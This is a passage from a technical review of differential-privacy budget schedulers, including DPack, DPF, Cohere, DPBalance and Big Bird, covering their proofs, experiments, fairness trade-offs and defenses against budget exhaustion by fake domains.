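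Suppose a block has a capacity of 1. One job has weight 2 and needs 0.01 of the block, while another has weight 100 and needs all of it. The small job scores 2/0.01 = 200 and the large one scores 100/1 = 100. DPack grants the small job, so the large one no longer fits, and the total weight is 2 instead of 100. Reducing the small job's demand and weight in proportion leaves its score unchanged, so the total weight can be made arbitrarily close to 0.

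Chekuri and Fox's lecture notes on approximation algorithms, *CS 598CSC* (2009), give an example of the same form. They also give the usual fix: compare the greedy selection with the single most valuable job and keep whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half the optimal value, but DPack's published algorithm does not include the comparison.

The proof also has an arithmetic error. A method that achieves at least half the optimum can fall short by a factor of 2, but the proof uses 1 + ½. Even with the repair, the argument would guarantee only about half the optimum, not the two thirds that its final inequality implies.

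The flaw would be easy to fix. DPack's first step already finds a nearly optimal selection for a single block, and the scheduler could grant that selection.

The flaw also does no harm when all weights are equal, because the greedy rule then grants the smallest jobs first, which fits in the largest possible number of jobs at the chosen order. With unequal weights, the rule still works well if every job is small. For example, Chekuri and Fox show that if no job needs more than 5% of the block, the greedy selection comes within 5% of the optimum.

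### Controlled experiments

To find out when DPack improves on DPF, Tholoniat and colleagues built an artificial workload in which they could control how much the jobs differed. They started with 620 curves, each giving a job's privacy loss at every order. The curves came from five kinds of computation: Gaussian noise, Laplace noise, a combination of the two, and each of the first two with a random sample of the data. Each block had a budget of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁷. All jobs and blocks were available from the start, and the researchers counted the jobs granted.

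The first test varied how much jobs differed in the number of blocks they requested. The average was 10, and every job had the same best order, 5. When jobs requested nearly the same number of blocks, DPack and DPF did about equally well. As the spread grew, DPack granted more jobs than DPF, reaching 161% more at the largest spread.

The second test varied the jobs' best orders while every job requested the same single block. To isolate the effect of the orders, the researchers rescaled the curves so that all jobs had the same minimum demand. DPack's advantage ranged from zero to 67%. The researchers acknowledge that in a real workload a job's size might be related to its best order, so the gain could be larger or smaller.

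DPack stayed within 23% of the optimum throughout both tests. A large gap was very unlikely in the second test, because with one block and equal weights, DPack's ranking is optimal as long as it finds the right order. The first test is better evidence because DPack has no useful guarantee in that setting.

A third test varied both settings at once, with seven blocks and a growing number of jobs. DPack matched the exact optimum for up to 200 jobs and took only slightly longer to run than DPF. Gurobi, the commercial program that computed the optimum, never finished with more jobs than that, so it is unknown how close DPack came beyond that point. As the queue grew further, DPack and DPF both ended up granting only one type of job, so even a well-packed block may serve a very narrow range of purposes.

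### Cohere: an exact solver and finer accounting

Küchler and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Intel Labs developed Cohere at about the same time. It also aims for efficiency, but relies mainly on two ways of measuring privacy loss more precisely.

The first is to divide blocks further, by user attributes such as region or year of birth. If one job studies region A and another studies region B, each with an ε of 0.5, Cohere deducts only 0.5 from each user's privacy budget, while a system that can't separate the regions deducts 1.0.

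The second is random sampling. If a job needs a quarter of the users, PrivateKube selects a quarter and deducts the full amount from their privacy budgets. Cohere includes each user with 25% probability and deducts a much smaller amount from everyone's budget, since an attacker doesn't know who is in the sample.

Splitting users by attributes creates a huge number of blocks, so Cohere merges those that every waiting job would use in the same way. It also sets aside any group of blocks with enough budget for all the jobs that request it. The remaining problem is often small enough for an exact solver. Each group only has to stay within its limit at one order, so the solver can switch each order's limit on or off but must leave at least one on in every group.

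Küchler and colleagues doubt that the number of jobs is the right measure, because a job with more budget can be far more useful. They assign each job a utility that grows with the square of the privacy budget it uses, is proportional to the amount of data it uses, and includes a random factor for the type of application. Their main tests simulated 40 weeks with about 500 new requests per week and a user-level budget of ε = 3. The four workloads ranged from simple counts to model training.

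DPack's method, tested under its earlier name, DPK, reached 96% of the optimal number of requests and 98% of the optimal utility. This is independent support for DPack, though these workloads were also synthetic.

The two groups disagree about exact solvers. Gurobi could not finish Tholoniat and colleagues' test with more than 200 jobs, but it solved all of Küchler and colleagues' workloads, taking 48 minutes on average for a whole simulation. DPK took between 3.5 and 22 minutes. Küchler and colleagues consider the extra computing time worthwhile because it saves budget that can never be replaced, and 48 minutes is a short delay for weekly decisions.

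Tholoniat and colleagues reply that Cohere's solver will have the same problem unless jobs request separate ranges of blocks. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since a typical job in Cohere's machine-learning workload selected half of the attribute range, and the requests overlapped heavily. The structure of the jobs may matter more, since every job in Cohere's sampling design draws on all the currently active groups of users, whereas the jobs in DPack's test used randomly chosen blocks. Küchler and colleagues themselves say that the solver's running time is hard to predict, so an operator who relies on it would be wise to keep a faster method as a backup.

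Küchler and colleagues got their largest gains from the accounting. When DPK chose the jobs in both systems, sampling alone let Cohere grant 1.1 to 1.2 times as many requests as PrivateKube, with 3.2 to 4.8 times the utility. Adding attributes raised this to 1.5 to 2.0 times the requests and 6.4 to 28 times the utility. The utility figures, unlike the request counts, depend heavily on the formula, which values a request a hundred times as much if it uses ten times the privacy budget. The researchers conclude that finer accounting matters more than the choice of scheduling algorithm, much as the switch to Rényi accounting did in the 2021 experiments.

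*DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) connects Cohere to a system that enforces several privacy limits at once, such as a strict limit for published statistics and a looser one for model training. Each added limit that could block a job is another constraint on the packing.

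## Where the two approaches part, and what the evidence shows

### How varied are real workloads?

DPack's advantage over DPF in the controlled tests grew with the variety of the jobs, so how much an organisation would gain from DPack depends on how varied its jobs are. Tholoniat and colleagues expect real jobs to vary a lot. For example, a daily summary might read only the newest block and add Laplace noise, while a large neural network might retrain on several blocks with Gaussian noise. The researchers had no record of such jobs from a working system, so they built a substitute called Alibaba-DP.

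It starts from a published log of a computing cluster at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The log covers 1.1 million jobs that 1,300 users submitted over three months. It contains no privacy demands, so the researchers derived them from other measurements:

- A job's memory use, in gigabyte-hours, determines its ε through a linear formula.
- The amount of data it read over the network determines how many blocks it requests, also through a linear formula.
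- The type of machine determines the kind of noise. A job that ran on ordinary processors gets one of three privacy-loss curves typical of statistics and simple models, chosen at random. A job that ran on graphics processors gets one of two curves typical of deep learning.

Every job requests the most recent blocks and has a weight of 1. The researchers kept one month of the log and dropped jobs that would need more than 100 blocks or an extreme amount of budget.

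DPack doesn't claim that jobs with high memory use need more privacy budget, only that memory use and privacy demand might have similar distributions, with many small requests and a few very large ones. It puts somewhat more trust in the network measure, because a job that reads little data over the network probably doesn't train on much data. The paper "cannot claim Alibaba-DP is realistic", but considers the workload more plausible than earlier ones.

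DPack gains when jobs differ in their number of blocks and in their best orders, and the main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers introduced some of this variety themselves. The differences in block counts at least reflect real differences in network use, but the variation in best orders depends heavily on the random choice of curves.

| Test | DPack's gain over DPF |
|---|---|
| Alibaba-DP, 90 blocks, varying number of jobs | 22–43% |
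| Alibaba-DP, 60,000 jobs, varying number of blocks | 30–71% |
| Alibaba-DP, varying time between scheduling runs | 28–52% |
| Alibaba-DP on Kubernetes | 15% |
| Amazon Reviews, equal weights | About zero |
| Amazon Reviews, random weights | 9–50% (total weight) |

Tholoniat and colleagues summarise the Alibaba-DP results by saying that DPack grants 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as DPF. The 22% gain at the low end of the first test is below that range, and so is the gain in the Kubernetes test, where DPack granted 1,269 jobs and DPF granted 1,100. The researchers don't explain the smaller Kubernetes gain, but it may be partly because that test drew only 4,190 jobs from two days of the log, which gave the schedulers fewer jobs to choose from. Jobs waited about equally long under both schedulers, and DPack took modestly more computing time.

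The researchers also reran the Amazon Reviews workload from the DPF paper. Here 63% of jobs requested a single block, 95% requested five or fewer, and every job had a best order of 4 or 5. With so little variety, DPack and DPF performed about equally well.

DPack outperformed DPF once the researchers gave the jobs random weights: 10, 50, 100 or 500 for neural networks and 1, 5, 10 or 50 for statistics. Weights magnify the effect of differences in how many blocks jobs request. Suppose one job with weight 50 needs 0.1 from each of ten blocks, and ten jobs with weight 10 each need 0.1 from a different one of those blocks. DPF scores the large job at 50/0.1 = 500 and the small ones at 100 each, so it serves the large job first. DPack scores the large job at only 50, because its total demand is 1, and serves the small ones first. Together, the small jobs use the same budget as the large one but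 are worth 100, twice as much. An organisation whose jobs differ greatly in value may therefore benefit from DPack even if the jobs' demands are fairly similar. But the 9–50% range depends on weights that the researchers call arbitrary.

A log from an organisation where many teams share one privacy budget would be much better evidence, but such organisations may be rare. Küchler and colleagues wrote in *DPolicy* (2025) that organisations' use of DP "remains largely confined to isolated data releases". One of their examples is Wikimedia, which used different definitions of a user and different time periods for its statistics on page views and on edits. The privacy losses of the two releases are therefore hard to combine, and a scheduler would first need both teams to state their demands in the same unit.

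Küchler and colleagues also doubt that one limit can suit a whole organisation. An ε large enough for useful model training is far too lax for a simple count, and they consider an ε of 7 or more practically meaningless as a guarantee against a worst-case attacker. DPack's controlled tests used an ε of 10. A stricter limit would allow fewer jobs, but the published results don't show whether DPack's advantage would grow or shrink.

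### What DPack costs in fairness

To measure how much fairness DPack gives up, Tholoniat and colleagues ran Alibaba-DP with 60,000 jobs, 90 blocks and N = 50, so a job's fair share of each block was 2% of the block's budget. About 41% of the jobs requested no more than that. DPack granted 45% more jobs than DPF overall, but the paper gives two incompatible accounts of what happened to the fair-share jobs.

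The researchers state in the introduction that DPF granted 90% of the fair-share jobs and DPack only 60%. If so, DPF served about 22,100 of the 24,600 fair-share jobs and DPack about 14,800, so DPack turned away a third of the small jobs that DPF would have served.

In the evaluation, they state that fair-share jobs made up 90% of the jobs DPF granted and 60% of those DPack granted. This is a much milder result. For every 100 jobs that DPF grants, DPack grants 145:

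| | Fair-share jobs | Larger jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPF | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| DPack | 87 | 58 | 145 |

Small jobs lose almost nothing here, and nearly six times as many large jobs run.

The two descriptions can't both be right. If DPF granted 90% of the fair-share jobs, and those made up 90% of its grants, its total number of grants would equal the number of fair-share jobs submitted. The same calculation with 60% gives DPack the same total, which contradicts the 45% gain. Tholoniat and colleagues made both statements in the first version of the paper, in 2022, so later editing didn't introduce the inconsistency. The description in the evaluation is more likely to be correct, because it appears alongside the details of the experiment. The group has published its code and workload, so other researchers could rerun the experiment to settle the question.

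Even then, the experiment would not measure the loss of DPF's strongest guarantee, the sharing incentive, which is a promise to grant certain modest jobs immediately. That guarantee did not apply because the experiment unlocked budget over time under both schedulers. The figures show only how strongly each scheduler favours small jobs.

Tholoniat and colleagues also call DPF's notion of fairness "somewhat arbitrary" because its promise covers only the first N jobs to request a block. In their own test, with 60,000 jobs and 90 blocks, the average block received at least 667 requests, so a promise to the first 50 would have covered at most 7.5% of them. A job's place in the queue is also a weak indicator of its importance.

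Any such guarantee, however, can cover only a limited number of jobs. Under basic composition, a block can't hold more than N jobs that each use 1/N of its budget. The operator can raise N to cover more jobs, but each then gets a smaller share.

DPF's guarantee can also help jobs that have to run on schedule. A team that computes a modest daily statistic can request each new block as soon as it appears, which usually puts it among the first N, and it then knows in advance that its job will run. DPack can't offer that assurance, because a job's chances depend on what else is in the queue. The first-N objection is therefore a good reason not to call DPF fair to everyone, but a weaker reason to give up the guarantee for workloads that include such jobs.

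### Fairness between teams

Both schedulers compare individual jobs, although the teams that submit the jobs are the ones who might complain about unfair treatment. *DPBalance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheduler that shares budget among teams instead. It is designed for a cloud service for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sending their raw data to a central server. Each customer of the service, called an analyst, submits several training jobs.

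They illustrate the problem with two analysts and two blocks, each with a budget of 1:

| Job | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Alice's second | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bob's first | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bob's second | 0.3 | 0.3 |

DPF and DPack both grant Bob's two jobs, because they have the smallest dominant shares and the smallest total demands. That leaves 0.3 in block 1 and 0.4 in block 2, which is too little for either of Alice's jobs. No three of the four jobs fit together, so no scheduler could grant more than two. Alice's first job and Bob's first job would also have fitted together, so serving both analysts would have done just as well, even by DPack's own measure.

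DPBalance works in two stages. It first divides the budget among analysts, then chooses jobs within each analyst's portion. The operator sets a parameter β that controls the balance between fairness and efficiency. In one important case, the first stage maximises

Σᵢ Uᵢ^(1−β) / (1 − β),

where Uᵢ is analyst i's dominant share, adjusted for how long the jobs have waited and how useful the data is to them. At β = 0 this is simply the total across analysts. At β = 2 it amounts to minimising the sum of 1/Uᵢ, so leaving any analyst with almost nothing is extremely costly. As β grows further, the worst-off analyst matters more and more.

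Liu and colleagues prove versions of DPF's properties for analysts, including the sharing incentive and freedom from envy, when β is above 1. Strategy-proofness holds only in a weak form, because an analyst who exaggerates may gain budget in one block but lose some in others. The proofs treat budget as continuously divisible, so they apply to the division among analysts but not to the second stage, where only whole jobs can run.

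In simulations with 100 devices and ten rounds of arrivals, DPBalance scored on average 1.4 to 3.5 times as high as DPF, DPack and first-come-first-served on efficiency, and 1.4 to 24 times as high on fairness. Liu and colleagues measured efficiency as the adjusted dominant share that analysts receive, which is the quantity DPBalance is built to optimise. They report no job counts for the simulations, so these figures don't show that DPBalance completes more jobs.

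This measure also rises when a scheduler gives a job more budget than it demanded, as DPBalance can. In the Alice and Bob example, DPBalance gives Bob's first job 1.25 times its demand, and Liu and colleagues count the result as 2.25 jobs, although only two run. Unspent privacy budget remains available to later jobs for as long as the data is kept, but Liu and colleagues treat the budget that DPF and DPack leave over as waste.

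The example is more convincing than the simulations because it needs no special measure of efficiency. It is also relevant to the trick of splitting a large job into small ones. DPack with equal weights rewards this trick too, because it counts each piece as a full success. A scheduler that first gives each team a portion of the budget removes much of the benefit of splitting, since the pieces have to share that portion.

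### When part of a demand is still useful

DPF and DPack both assume that a job is useless without its full demand. Ponte and Ferecatu (2026), in *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation*, describe a case where this is not true. A retailer tests several versions of a banner or recommendation and learns which works best for each group of customers. An outside tracker that sees what a visitor is shown can guess which group the visitor belongs to. To limit this, the retailer sometimes shows a version at random. With K versions and a privacy budget of ξ for the visitor, the probability of a random choice is

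K / (K − 1 + e^ξ).

With two versions, the choice is random 97.5% of the time at a budget of 0.05 and about 9.5% of the time at a budget of 3. At a budget of zero the choice is always random, so the experiment still runs but the retailer can't use its results to choose a version. A larger budget lets the retailer show the apparent winner more often.

Extra budget helps some experiments more than others, so Ponte and Ferecatu give it to the one where it most reduces regret, the reward lost by not always showing the best version. They keep moving budget until a little more would help every experiment equally. If one experiment has 1,000 visitors and another has 10,000, a total budget of 4 is split between them, but a total of 1.5 all goes to the larger one.

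They tested the method in simulations based on 78 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS. It often produced substantially more clicks than an equal split of the same total budget. The gain was largest at intermediate budgets, such as 5 to 20 for the whole firm. Neither method could achieve much with very little budget, and both approached the best possible result when the budget was large.

This is a different problem from protecting people whose data trains a model, and Ponte and Ferecatu did not compare their method with DPF or DPack. But some training jobs also lose little from a smaller privacy budget. Luo and colleagues' review classifier, for example, lost little when it had plenty of data.

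To use partial grants for training, the scheduler would need to know how each model's accuracy changes with budget. Ponte and Ferecatu can estimate the value of extra budget from the numbers of versions and visitors. A scheduler for model training would probably have to rely on estimates from the teams, who would have a reason to exaggerate.

*Residual Privacy Budgeting with Weighted Scarcity Allocation for Online Query Answering* (Khoshmehr and Beltran, 2026) describes a system that saves privacy budget by reusing earlier answers. If a statistic needs 0.05 units of budget to be accurate enough, and the system has already released the same statistic using 0.03, it uses only 0.02 on a new answer and combines the two. When the remaining budget can't cover the difference, the system can still give a partial allocation. The main proofs cover only exact repeats of a single number with Gaussian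 noise, so it is unclear how much budget this would save in model training.

They also prove that when budget is scarce and queries arrive one at a time, no method is guaranteed to satisfy more than 1/n of the queries that a planner with full knowledge of the future could satisfy, where n is the number of queries. Suppose the first query needs all the remaining budget. If the system grants it, there may be nothing left for many small queries that follow, but if the system refuses, there may be no later queries to use the budget. DPF and DPack reduce this risk by unlocking budget gradually and letting jobs wait, but they still have no information about which jobs will arrive later.

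### When competitors are not trusted

PrivateKube assumes that the programmers competing for budget follow its rules. That assumption is unsafe on the web, where anyone can register a domain and start asking for data. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Geambasu co-wrote, addresses this problem in the Attribution API, a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The API lets advertisers learn how often people who saw an ad went on to buy something, without tracking individuals across sites. Each browser keeps its own privacy budget for each period, such as a week, and deducts from that budget before sending an encrypted report.

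The draft originally relied mainly on a separate budget for each advertiser. The standard's drafters already knew that privacy losses add up if advertisers pool their results. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues prove that separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. One shop's results may affect how much it bids for ads, and its bids affect which ads a person sees. Those ads enter the data that a second shop measures, so the second shop can learn more about the person than its own budget allows.

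Adding a shared limit as a backup doesn't repair the separate guarantees. A query may fail because other advertisers have used up the shared limit. Since their queries depend on their earlier results, the failure can reveal something about the data. In both cases, the worst-case privacy loss to one advertiser can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

The researchers therefore recommend one global budget across all advertisers as the basis for the guarantee. But an attacker can then register many fake domains and use up the budget, leaving honest advertisers with empty reports. Big Bird sets quotas on how much budget can be used through each site that shows ads and each site that records purchases. It also caps how many of these quotas a single user action, such as a click, can activate. With these limits, an attacker needs real people to visit and interact with its sites, not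 just more domains.

The W3C draft now uses Big Bird's algorithm to manage the budget and has a new section on the limits of separate budgets. By August 2026 it had reached wide review, a stage before formal recommendation. The research team has close ties to the companies involved. Benjamin Case of Meta and Martin Thomson of Mozilla co-wrote the Big Bird paper and edit the standard. Tholoniat now works at Google, Geambasu has been affiliated with Meta, and another co-author, Alison Caulfield, has been affiliated with Microsoft. According to the paper, the changes to the draft went through the W3C's public process.

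Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues credit the quotas and the cap, not a rule for ranking requests, for Big Bird's resistance to attack. Ranking alone would offer little protection, since both DPF and DPack favour small requests and an attacker can send any number of them. A company could similarly use quotas to limit each team's share of a global budget before DPF or DPack ranks the jobs. The global limit would still protect the people in the data, and no team could use up the budget by submitting more jobs.
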